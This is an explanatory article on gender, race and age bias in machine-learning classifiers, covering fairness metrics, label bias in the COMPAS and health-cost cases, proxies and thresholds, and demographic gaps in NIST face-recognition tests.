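# Gender, race and age bias in machine learning classifiers, and the limits of debiasing

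## What counts as bias in a classifier, and how is it measured?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to a category. Police forces use classifiers to judge whether two photographs show the same face, banks use them to sort loan applicants, and welfare offices use them to pick out claims for investigation. Many of these programs make more mistakes, or different mistakes, for some genders, races and age groups than for others. A single figure for overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose a classifier is tested on 900 people from one group and 100 from another, and gets 855 of the first group and 60 of the second right. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, but its accuracy is 95% for the larger group and 60% for the smaller one.

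Breaking accuracy down by group helps, but two groups with the same accuracy can still be subject to different kinds of error. Much of the current debate began with COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants in US courts for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but in different ways. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts, Black defendants were wrongly labelled high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants, while white defendants were more often wrongly labelled low-risk. The company responded that a given score corresponded to the same chance of reoffending regardless of race. Both claims fitted the data, and the two sides disagreed about which measure had to be equal across groups.

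### Scores, thresholds and labels

Most classifiers compute a score that is meant to be higher when yes is more likely to be the right answer, and they give a yes to anyone whose score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold gives a yes to more people for whom it is correct, but also to more people for whom it is wrong, so whoever sets the threshold is deciding which mistakes to tolerate.

Developers rarely write the scoring rule by hand. They collect past cases, each with a training label (the recorded answer, such as "repaid" or "defaulted"), and an algorithm adjusts the rule until its outputs fit the labels. Ordinary training, which the technical literature calls empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the rule h that makes the total penalty for errors as small as possible:

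minimise Σᵢ R(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the information about person i, yᵢ is that person's label, and R is the penalty when the rule's prediction from xᵢ disagrees with yᵢ. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) uses a rule of this kind as the baseline for judging attempts to reduce bias. The sum counts every example equally and has no term for groups, so a rule can do badly on a group that makes up 5% of the data and still have a low total.

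A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender, race or age, for which unequal treatment is restricted by law or considered wrong. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the predicted outcome is true. In practice, "true" nearly always means true according to the label, which may be a poor stand-in for the actual outcome. For example, ProPublica checked COMPAS against later arrests, which are not the same as crimes.

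### One classifier, two groups

Take a classifier that flags people, and two groups of 1,000. In group A, 500 people are truly positive, meaning that a yes is correct for them. In group B, 200 are. The base rates are 50% and 20%. In both groups the classifier flags 80% of the people who are truly positive (its true positive rate) and 20% of the people who are truly negative (its false positive rate). A confusion matrix sets the classifier's outputs against the true answers:

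| Group A | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Truly negative | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

| Group B | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Truly negative | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

The top row of each matrix holds the true positives (TP) and false negatives (FN), and the bottom row holds the false positives (FP) and true negatives (TN). The usual group measures of fairness each require some ratio of these cells to be the same in both groups.

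| Measure | Quantity that must be equal | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) / everyone | 50% | 32% | No |
| Equal opportunity | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Equalised odds | TP / (TP + FN), and also FP / (FP + TN) | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% | Yes |
| Predictive parity | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 50% | No |
| Accuracy parity | (TP + TN) / everyone | 80% | 80% | Yes |

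So the same classifier is fair by some measures and unfair by others when applied to the same people. Better testing would not resolve this conflict, since nothing in the example is uncertain. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that such conflicts are unavoidable outside special cases.

It helps to check definitions before comparing numbers from the original papers. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) calls the field's terminology "wildly inconsistent", and demographic parity has several other names, including statistical parity. It is especially easy to confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong, because either could be described as "how often it wrongly flags people". In group B, the classifier flags 160 of the 800 people who are truly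 negative, so the false positive rate is 20%. But 160 of the 320 people it flags are truly negative, so 50% of its flags are wrong.

### What each measure captures

Write Ŷ for the classifier's output, Y for the true answer and G for the group, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Demographic parity is then

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).

This criterion fits the view that a benefit should reach every group in equal proportion. Under a looser version, the four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of another group's is a warning sign. In the example, the ratio is 32 to 50, or 64%.

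Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that demographic parity can permit a classifier that is inaccurate for one group and rule out one that is perfectly accurate. In the example, a developer could satisfy it by leaving group A's flags unchanged and flagging 500 people in group B at random. Both groups would then be flagged at a rate of 50%, but about 400 of the 500 flags in group B would be wrong. A perfect classifier would fail because it would flag 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

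Their alternative is equalised odds:

Under the equalized odds criterion, a classifier is biased if its true positive rate or false positive rate differs between groups A and B. A classifier meets the criterion when P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and for y = 1, where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y is the true label and G is the group.

Equalized odds requires that people with the same true outcome have the same chance of a positive prediction, whatever their group. A perfect classifier always meets this requirement. Equal opportunity applies it only to people whose true outcome is positive (y = 1). Hardt and colleagues designed equal opportunity for cases where a positive prediction benefits the person. In lending, for example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of receiving one in every group. When a positive prediction leads to an investigation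 or detention, the false positive rate, which equal opportunity leaves out, matters most to an innocent person.

Predictive parity turns the condition around:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B).

One criterion is that a classifier's flags should be correct equally often in each group. This matters to an official who has to decide how seriously to take a flag. If flags are correct 80% of the time in group A but only 50% of the time in group B, the classifier fails this criterion.

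Calibration applies the same idea to the score S instead of the final yes or no. For every value s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B),

and a stricter version adds that both sides must equal s, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are truly positive. The example can serve here too, if one treats "flagged" and "not flagged" as a score with only two values. "Flagged" goes with an 80% chance of being truly positive in group A and a 50% chance in group B. "Not flagged" goes with 20% in group A (100 of 500) and about 6% in group B (40 of 680). Calibration fails at both values. A developer could repair it by giving out four different scores, 0.80 and 0.20 in group A and 0.50 and 0.06 in group B, but then the program has to use group membership to compute the score. Ordinary training on real data often produces calibrated scores without anyone aiming for them, which is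 why some researchers doubt that the measure is much use for detecting bias, as Fleisher notes in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*.

Worst-group accuracy is a different sort of quantity, because it does not compare groups at all. It is simply the lowest accuracy that any group gets:

min over g of P(Ŷ = Y | G = g).

This measure is 80% in the example and was 60% in the test of 900 and 100 people at the start. A developer can improve any of the parity measures by making the classifier worse for the group that already does well, but cannot improve this measure that way.

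All of these measures use figures for whole groups. Individual fairness instead requires that similar people get similar outputs, and counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have got the same output if they had belonged to another group. Most experiments leave both out because, as Tan and colleagues explain, it is hard to specify how similar two people in photographs are, and few datasets come with a causal graph (a map of which characteristics influence which), which is needed to test counterfactual fairness.

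A real audit must also account for chance, which the worked example leaves out. With 800 truly negative people in group B, a measured false positive rate of 20% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. If the auditor looks only at older women of one race and finds just 20 truly negative people among them, the margin grows to about 18 points, and a ten-point gap between that subgroup and another may be due to chance. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that the usual practice of comparing a raw gap with a fixed cut-off raises false alarms in small intersecting groups and misses real disparities in large ones. It proposes using a statistical test that adapts to the size of the group, and acknowledging openly that below a certain size the data cannot show whether the classifier is unfair.

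### When is a gap a wrong?

Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, applies the term to results that are "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate". This accurately reflects how people use the word, but it combines measurable properties, such as inaccuracy, with moral judgments, such as injustice, and a result can have one without the other.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, gives a clear example of how a predictor can violate most statistical measures of fairness without anyone being treated unfairly. Everyone gets a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A program uses the label as its score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and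 10 with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land in line with their labels, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The program predicts heads for 12 people in room A and 10 in room B, and those predictions are right 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B. The false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B. These rates differ because the coins in room A have chances further from 0.5, which makes their outcomes easier to predict. The program violates every one of the eleven measures on Hedden's list except calibration.

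Hedden concludes that only calibration could be a requirement of fairness. An obvious objection is that the rooms in his example differ from races, because nobody has been oppressed for being in room B and being there does not change how a coin lands. Hedden grants this and replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a condition is not necessary. That seems logically right, but it doesn't show how often a gap between real groups is as innocent as the one between the rooms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that past injustice is itself a reason to care when a model works less well for a disadvantaged group.

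Calibration is also an imperfect test of fairness. Fleisher imagines a city that gives every house the top score for lead paint, because a missed case can poison a child and treatment is cheap. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead in their walls, so the same score corresponds to different risks for different groups, yet nobody has grounds for complaint. Conversely, a bank could deliberately turn Black applicants down by scoring everyone on postcode alone, and the scores could still be calibrated. Fleisher proposes treating all these measures as evidence. A gap between groups is a reason to suspect unfairness, but the strength of that reason depends on the task, and further facts can defeat it.

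The further facts are mostly of three sorts: what a positive prediction does to the person who receives it, how the gap arises, and whether anything justifies it. In the running example, the gap in predictive parity comes entirely from the difference in base rates. If a flag leads to a fraud investigation, an innocent person has the same 20% risk of being flagged in either group, which is a decent answer to a complaint from group B. That answer is weaker if investigators treat flags from both groups equally seriously, because half of the people they call in from group B have done nothing. It is weaker still if group B's base rate comes from labels that are themselves unfair. If a flag led to an offer of free help, hardly anyone would mind being a false positive. The measures don't capture these differences because they depend only on outputs, true answers and group membership. Hardt and colleagues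 call such measures "oblivious" and prove that situations which call for different verdicts can produce identical statistics.

People disagree about what makes discrimination wrong, even when they agree on the facts. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) surveys proposed answers, including unwarranted prejudice, harm to the person, the subordination of a social group, and a failure to treat someone as an individual. The choice matters for classifiers because a program built without prejudice can still harm people or subordinate a group, and almost any statistical prediction can be accused of not treating people as individuals. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) proposes judging the fairness of the procedure separately from the justice of the distribution it produces.

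The further argument also appears in US employment law, where the doctrine of disparate impact allows challenges to a hiring test that screens out one group at a higher rate, even if nobody intended it. The employer can respond that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, writes that the question for any screening tool is whether it measures what the job requires. Long-standing federal guidelines explain how an employer can show that a test is job-related, but their interpretive parts may be rescinded. The National Law Review reported that the commission's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to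 the White House for review.

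## Where do differences by gender, race and age come from?

Differences between groups can enter a classifier at any stage of its construction, from the history behind the records to the choice of threshold. In *Bias in AI systems*, Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour (2026) group the sources into four families: inequality already present in the data, faults in selecting and measuring people, training optimized only for average accuracy, and feedback from a classifier's own outputs. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, written with hospital models in mind, groups them by stage of development instead, which is more practical because it shows who could have prevented the problem.

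### Records, samples and images

Some differences exist before anyone collects data. Ahmad and colleagues cite gender wage gaps of 17% to 21%, and a finding that Black and Latinx mortgage borrowers in the United States paid 5.4 to 7.7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than white borrowers with comparable credit risk. A classifier trained on pay or lending records will tend to reproduce these patterns even if the records are accurate.

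A sample can also leave out part of the population. According to *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, the Framingham score for heart disease predicted well for white populations of European descent but overestimated average risk in other populations. Ordinary training makes this worse because it gives small groups little weight.

Biased classifiers are probably most often blamed on too few examples of the disadvantaged group, but this explanation may be overrated. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered the training data of seven standard datasets and tested the resulting classifiers on unaltered data. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group's examples, changed some or all of its positive labels to negative, and varied how well the other inputs predicted group membership (that is, how strong the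 proxies were). Removing examples did less harm than the literature had suggested, while wrong labels combined with strong proxies could do far more. A likely reason is that data from a large group also helps with a small one if the same features predict the outcome in both. Missing examples should matter more where those patterns differ between groups. Only two of the seven datasets consisted of images.

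A photograph with poor contrast holds less information, which no later step can restore. Poor contrast can also distort the labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) discusses dermatology, where people make training labels by tracing the outlines of skin lesions by hand. Lesions stand out less on some skin tones, and annotators often compensate by drawing the outline too tight or too loose. Random errors do limited damage because they tend to cancel out over many images, but these errors are systematic and fall mainly on one group.

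### A wrong label: health-care costs as a measure of need

The best-known case of a wrong label comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that helped hospitals choose patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million people in the United States each year. The program computed a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

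Outside researchers rarely see a commercial system's inputs, outputs and training label together. Obermeyer and colleagues had all three for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, covering 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of the system's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

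The difference came from the label the developer chose. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developer had trained the program to predict the next year's medical costs. Sicker people do cost more on average, but among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including practical barriers to getting care, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. An accurate prediction of cost would therefore understate Black patients' needs. The program did predict cost accurately. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

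The researchers estimated the effect on enrolment by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used data on how ill people turned out to be, which no program has in advance. A second experiment, in which the researchers trained three new models in the same way but on different labels, is a better guide to what a developer could achieve. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3% of risk.

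| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, and the selected patients accounted for more of the illness but less of the cost. Human review had raised the share of Black patients much less. The patients actually enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

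The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the inputs and the training process but replaced cost as the prediction target with an index combining health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

These results describe one product in the mid-2010s and a trial repair, and are not evidence about the scores that hospitals use in 2026. Later researchers have used the case mainly to test new methods. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a tool called AEquity, which identified the less biased label from the records of only 1,024 patients.

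### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even a label that measures the right thing can be missing for most of the relevant people, because an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are observed. This problem is called *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. Courts want to predict whether a defendant would miss a hearing or commit a new crime if released, but the records show this only for defendants whom judges released, since those held in jail could do neither. Similarly, a city such as Amsterdam learns whether a welfare claim is fraudulent only if its officials investigate it.

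This affects the measurement of fairness as well as the training. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups would repay a loan, but past loan officers accepted 80 of them in group A and only 40 in group B. A new classifier approves 95% of the accepted borrowers in both groups, so its true positive rates look equal in the bank's records. But it approves only 20% of the good borrowers the officers rejected, who number 20 in group A and 60 in group B. Its actual true positive rates are 80% for group A and 50% for group B, and the bank cannot discover this because it never lent to the people the officers rejected.

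*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that demographic parity can be measured even when outcomes are missing, because it does not depend on them. For the other measures, a developer can train a second model to predict the missing outcomes, but the fairness estimate is then only as good as that model.

### Proxies, shared models and thresholds

Leaving gender or race out of a classifier's inputs rarely hides it, because other inputs can act as proxies. Medical images can reveal race, and Ceccon and colleagues give names on a CV and browsing histories as other examples. They measure the strength of proxies by training a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the permitted inputs together, since several weak proxies can jointly predict it well.

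Proxies are especially harmful when the label is also wrong. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. Living there therefore predicts more future arrests but less future crime, so a model trained to predict arrests will raise that person's risk score when it should lower it.

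They turn this into a rule. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded label, X the inputs already in the model and Z a further input. For models linear in Z, adding Z makes predictions of Y worse if, among people with the same X, Z is positively correlated with Y′ but negatively correlated with Y, or the reverse. They also tested leaving inputs out, using the synthetic version of the patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model predicted future cost from 150 inputs, and another from 128, which left out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model selected more high-need patients and more Black patients at every programme size. The rule is harder to apply to most datasets because they don't record the true outcome, so the developer has to guess how Z relates to it.

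Leaving group membership out can also cause harm. A model that applies the same weights to everyone goes wrong if an input means different things in different groups. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) studies a disease-risk score that uses family history, which medical data record less completely for Black people. A blank family history is therefore weaker evidence of low risk for a Black patient than for a white one, and the race-blind score underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race as an input raised the Black share of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%.

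Dropping demographic inputs helped Black patients in one health dataset, and adding race helped them in another. These results are compatible. The label was distorted in the cost data, and demographic inputs helped the model predict that distortion. In the family-history data, including race helped the model correct for a distorted input.

The last choice is the threshold. Suppose the scores of innocent people follow a bell curve in both groups, with group B's curve half a standard deviation higher. A threshold at group A's average flags 50% of innocent people in A and 69% in B. Raising it by two standard deviations reduces these figures to 2.3% and 6.7%. The gap shrinks from 19 percentage points to about 4, but innocent people in B go from being 1.4 times as likely to be flagged as those in A to 2.9 times. Whether the stricter threshold is fairer therefore depends on whether fairness is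 measured by the difference between the two rates or by their ratio. The consequences of crossing a threshold also matter. In the health-cost case, patients just below the 97th percentile depended on a doctor's judgment, and patients below the 55th did not get that review.

### Gender, race and age as data

All these comparisons need someone to sort people into groups, and that is a rougher business than the formulas suggest. Ceccon and colleagues list how some widely used datasets do it:

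| Dataset and outcome | Groups compared | Share with the positive outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adult: income above $50,000 | Male / female | 31% / 11% |
| German: good credit risk | Over 25 / 25 or younger | 73% / 58% |
| COMPAS: no reoffence | Caucasian / African-American | 61% / 48% |
| Folktables: employed | Caucasian / other | 57% / 50% |
| Fitzpatrick17k: skin condition present | Light skin / dark skin | 28% / 19% |

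Age is continuous, so any grouping is partly arbitrary. The German credit data group a 26-year-old with a 70-year-old but not with a 25-year-old, and a different cutoff could enlarge a gap or hide it. Age is also often relevant to the outcome being predicted. Heart disease becomes more common with age, so a heart-risk score that flagged the same share of every age band would fail to reflect that difference in risk. Differences in risk don't justify lower accuracy at some ages, however, which *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* reports for SCORE2, a heart-risk score used in Europe.

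Studies measure race in different ways. Obermeyer and colleagues used self-reports in hospital records and classed patients as Black if they identified as Black, even if they also gave another race. Dermatology datasets use skin type, and Parikh and colleagues group four estimated tones into "lighter" and "darker". Some face recognition tests use region of birth. A gap found with one measure may not appear with another, because skin tone affects what a camera records, whereas unequal treatment by a hospital may depend on how staff perceive a patient or where the patient lives.

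Datasets usually record gender as one of two values. An audit using such data cannot measure how often the classifier fails people who fit neither, however large the sample.

### Fairness measured against a biased label

Biased labels are a first limit on debiasing. Most fairness measures compare the classifier's outputs with the labels, so a biased classifier can pass if the labels are biased too. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in each group need help, but the labels record all 200 in group A and only 100 in group B. A classifier that perfectly reproduces these labels satisfies equalised odds, predictive parity and accuracy parity, yet it misses half of those in need in group B and nobody in group A. Demographic parity would show a difference, because the classifier selects 20% of group A and 10% of group B, but a defender could attribute that to different base rates.

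Bias in the health-cost program was even harder to detect. When the researchers checked its scores against cost, they were close to calibrated by race. A test for demographic parity would not have revealed the bias either. Black patients made up 17.7% of those automatically put forward and only 11.9% of the sample, so they looked over-served until someone measured how ill they were. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional check of the label's validity would also have missed the problem, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use.

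Blum and Stangl (2019), however, proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness constraint can undo certain kinds of label bias, even when the developer sees only the biased data. They assume that group A's data are unbiased, but that group B's data are missing some positive examples, have others relabelled as negative, or both. Ordinary training may then do badly. Suppose the best possible classifier would label 300 people in group B as positive, of whom 200 truly are and 100 are not. If two thirds of the positive examples are missing from the training data, about 67 remain against 100 negatives, and the rule with the fewest errors on that data labels them all as negative.

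Equal opportunity prevents this mistake by requiring the same true positive rate in both groups. A classifier that rejects everyone in group B has a true positive rate of zero there, so it would also need a rate of zero in group A, where the data are good and missing every positive example would cause many errors. The best classifier still satisfies the constraint on the damaged data because the damage affects group B's positive examples at random, which leaves the true positive rate unchanged.

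The proof needs group B to be small enough and the outcomes predictable enough. Let r be group B's share of the population, and η the rate at which true outcomes differ from the best classifier's predictions. Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of group B's positive and negative examples that stay in the data, and ν the share of the remaining positives that someone mislabels. Training with equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

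(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0 and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

If the first condition fails, a classifier that rejects everybody looks better on the biased data; if the second fails, one that accepts everybody does. Both conditions hold, however severe the damage to the data, when group B is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter. Equalised odds works when examples are missing but not when labels are wrong. Reweighting works for either problem alone but not for both together, and Blum and Stangl found demographic parity inadequate for either problem.

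The theorem also assumes unlimited data, equal true base rates, and evenly spread errors. Blum and Stangl defend equal base rates by citing offences that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) proves that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient in the original setting. It also extends recovery to other distributions, under suitable conditions on the bias, if the best available classifier is itself fair and robust.

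The original theorem does not apply to the health-cost case. Black patients in the sample had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions and white patients 1.2, so the base rates of need were probably unequal, and there is no reason to think that barriers to care suppressed costs at random. Developers cannot test the theorem's assumptions with the biased labels alone. They also need an independent measurement of the true outcome, such as the laboratory results that Obermeyer and colleagues used.

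## How large are the gaps in face recognition and face analysis?

Face recognition mostly avoids the problem of biased labels, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and official files usually record the answer. Government testers have also measured its errors by gender, race and age on millions of photographs.

### Four tasks and three error rates

Programs that process faces do several jobs, and a result for one job is weak evidence about the others. Given a single photograph, a gender classifier sorts the face into one of two categories, and an age estimator outputs a number of years. One-to-one matching compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person, as when a border gate checks a traveller against a passport. One-to-many search compares one photograph with a gallery, such as a police file of mugshots.

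Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, explain how matching works. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers that relate to identity, and the program computes a similarity score from two such lists. If the score reaches the threshold, the program declares a match. The network has usually never seen either person before. Three error rates describe the results:

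| Rate | Definition |
|---|---|
| False match rate | Among pairs of photographs of different people, the share that the program declares a match |
| False non-match rate | Among pairs of photographs of the same person, the share that the program fails to match |
| False positive identification rate | Among searches for people who are not in the gallery, the share that return somebody anyway |

The false match rate is a false positive rate calculated over pairs of photographs rather than people. The false non-match rate (the rate of misses) is one minus the true positive rate.

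The harm each type of error causes depends on how the system is used. When a phone fails to recognise its owner, a second attempt usually works, whereas a false match lets a stranger unlock it. In a search for suspects, a false match can lead the police to an innocent person.

### Gender Shades and NIST's 2019 study

Much of the public debate goes back to *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The researchers used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by gender and skin type. The classifiers got the gender wrong for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

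In a 2019 follow-up audit, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the three companies had updated their products and reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, did much worse on the same group, with error rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, Microsoft improved by balancing its training data.

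These figures describe gender classification by products from 2017 and 2018. Critics have often cited them against face recognition, which Grother and colleagues call a mistake because the two tasks work differently. Their study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured the equivalent gaps in face matching and searching. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US mugshots, visa files, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings. Only the mugshot records included race. For the other photographs, the researchers used country of birth as a stand-in for race and included only 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

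False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. In US mugshots, the false match rate was highest for American Indians. Women had more false matches than men in every dataset, but the difference was smaller than the difference by race. Children and old people had more false matches than middle-aged adults.

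Several algorithms developed in China reversed part of the pattern and had low false match rates on East Asian faces. A 2011 study described by the Federation of American Scientists similarly found that Western algorithms did better on white faces and East Asian algorithms on East Asian ones. Both findings suggest that training data explain part of the gap. The data probably don't explain all of it, since some experiments have found unequal results even after training on balanced data.

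### The gaps in NIST's continuing tests

NIST still tests any algorithm that a developer submits, and *FRTE Demographics* describes its method for one-to-one matching. For each algorithm, NIST sets a single threshold at which the overall false match rate is 0.00003, or about one pair in 33,000. It then compares good frontal portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, and calculates a false match rate for each combination of two sexes, five age groups and five regions. These pairs are a demanding test because such people tend to look alike. They are also realistic, since somebody who borrows a passport will pick one whose owner resembles them.

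The table below gives the main ratios. Most come from the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of NIST's March 2025 results. The last row comes from a June 2026 talk by Patrick Grother of NIST (Grother 2026, in *Face Recognition*).

| Groups compared | Algorithm | Ratio of false match rates |
|---|---|---|
| West African women over 65 / Eastern European men aged 35–50 | Most accurate algorithm | 358 |
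| West Africans / Eastern Europeans | Most accurate algorithm | 17.4 |
| West Africans / Eastern Europeans | Average of the ten most accurate | 23 |
| Women / men | Average of the ten most accurate | 4.6 |
| Over 65 / aged 20–35 | Average of the ten most accurate | 2.9 |
| Nigerian women over 65 / Polish men aged 20–35 | Innovatrics, March 2023 | about 220 |

The ratios reach three digits because the separate gaps compound. Multiplying the average ratios for region, sex and age gives about 307, close to the 358 for the most accurate algorithm. An audit that examined race, gender and age separately would find no ratio above 23.

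The most accurate algorithm wrongly matched about one pair of people in 15,000 in its best group and about one in 50 in its worst. The Innovatrics algorithm wrongly matched one in 16,000 and one in 72. Even the best groups had about twice the overall rate of one in 33,000, which must include many easier pairs, such as a young man and an old woman, that the software almost never confuses. A buyer who reads "one in 33,000" on a specification sheet should expect a higher rate among people who look alike.

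Some of the measured gap may not be real. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the narrowest groups have the least data, and that dividing one noisy estimate by another amplifies the noise. Cameras and lighting also differ between countries. A visa photograph filed under the wrong name can register as a false match, and these errors may be more common in some countries than in others. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation that the company finds only about a 1.5-fold difference between races in practice. His figure is weaker evidence than NIST's because it comes from a vendor and has no published data behind it, but the difference between 1.5 and 23 shows how much the answer may depend on the photographs and the method.

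The trend is mixed. The Federation's analysis tracked companies that had submitted several versions of their software. Some had cut both the absolute and the relative gap within two or three years, while others had become more accurate overall but their relative gap had stayed the same or grown. In September, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that the gaps remained in NIST's latest results.

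### Why misses follow the photograph and false matches do not

A false non-match happens when a program fails to match two photographs of the same person, often because the photographs are poor. NIST gives two examples. Too little light can under-expose dark skin, and too much can over-expose fair skin. If staff don't adjust the camera for very tall or very short people, it photographs them at an angle. The affected group then has worse pictures and more false non-matches, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for every group when the pictures are equally good.

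The 2019 study allows a comparison close to a natural experiment, because it tested both mugshots and border crossing photographs. US police take mugshots with a standard set-up that gives good images of people of all races, and on these Black and white people had the lowest false non-match rates. Border crossing photographs are taken more hastily and are of poorer quality, and on these the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. When false non-match rates differ between groups, improving the lighting and cameras may therefore be a better first step than changing the algorithm.

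False matches, by contrast, occur when the program gives high similarity scores to photographs of two different people. For some groups, the whole distribution of these scores is higher. One likely cause is that the training data included too few people from that group. The Federation of American Scientists gives the extreme example of a network trained on photographs of only one Black person. It would learn to treat dark skin as that person's distinguishing feature, and would learn nothing that distinguishes one Black person from another. A sharper photograph doesn't help, because the network has not learned which details to use.

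This division is not absolute, because very poor images also produce false matches. Grother shows that 32 by 24 pixel images can give high similarity scores for different people, and that turning the head away from the camera raises both kinds of error. A blurred still from a security camera can therefore add to the false matches that a group already has with good portraits.

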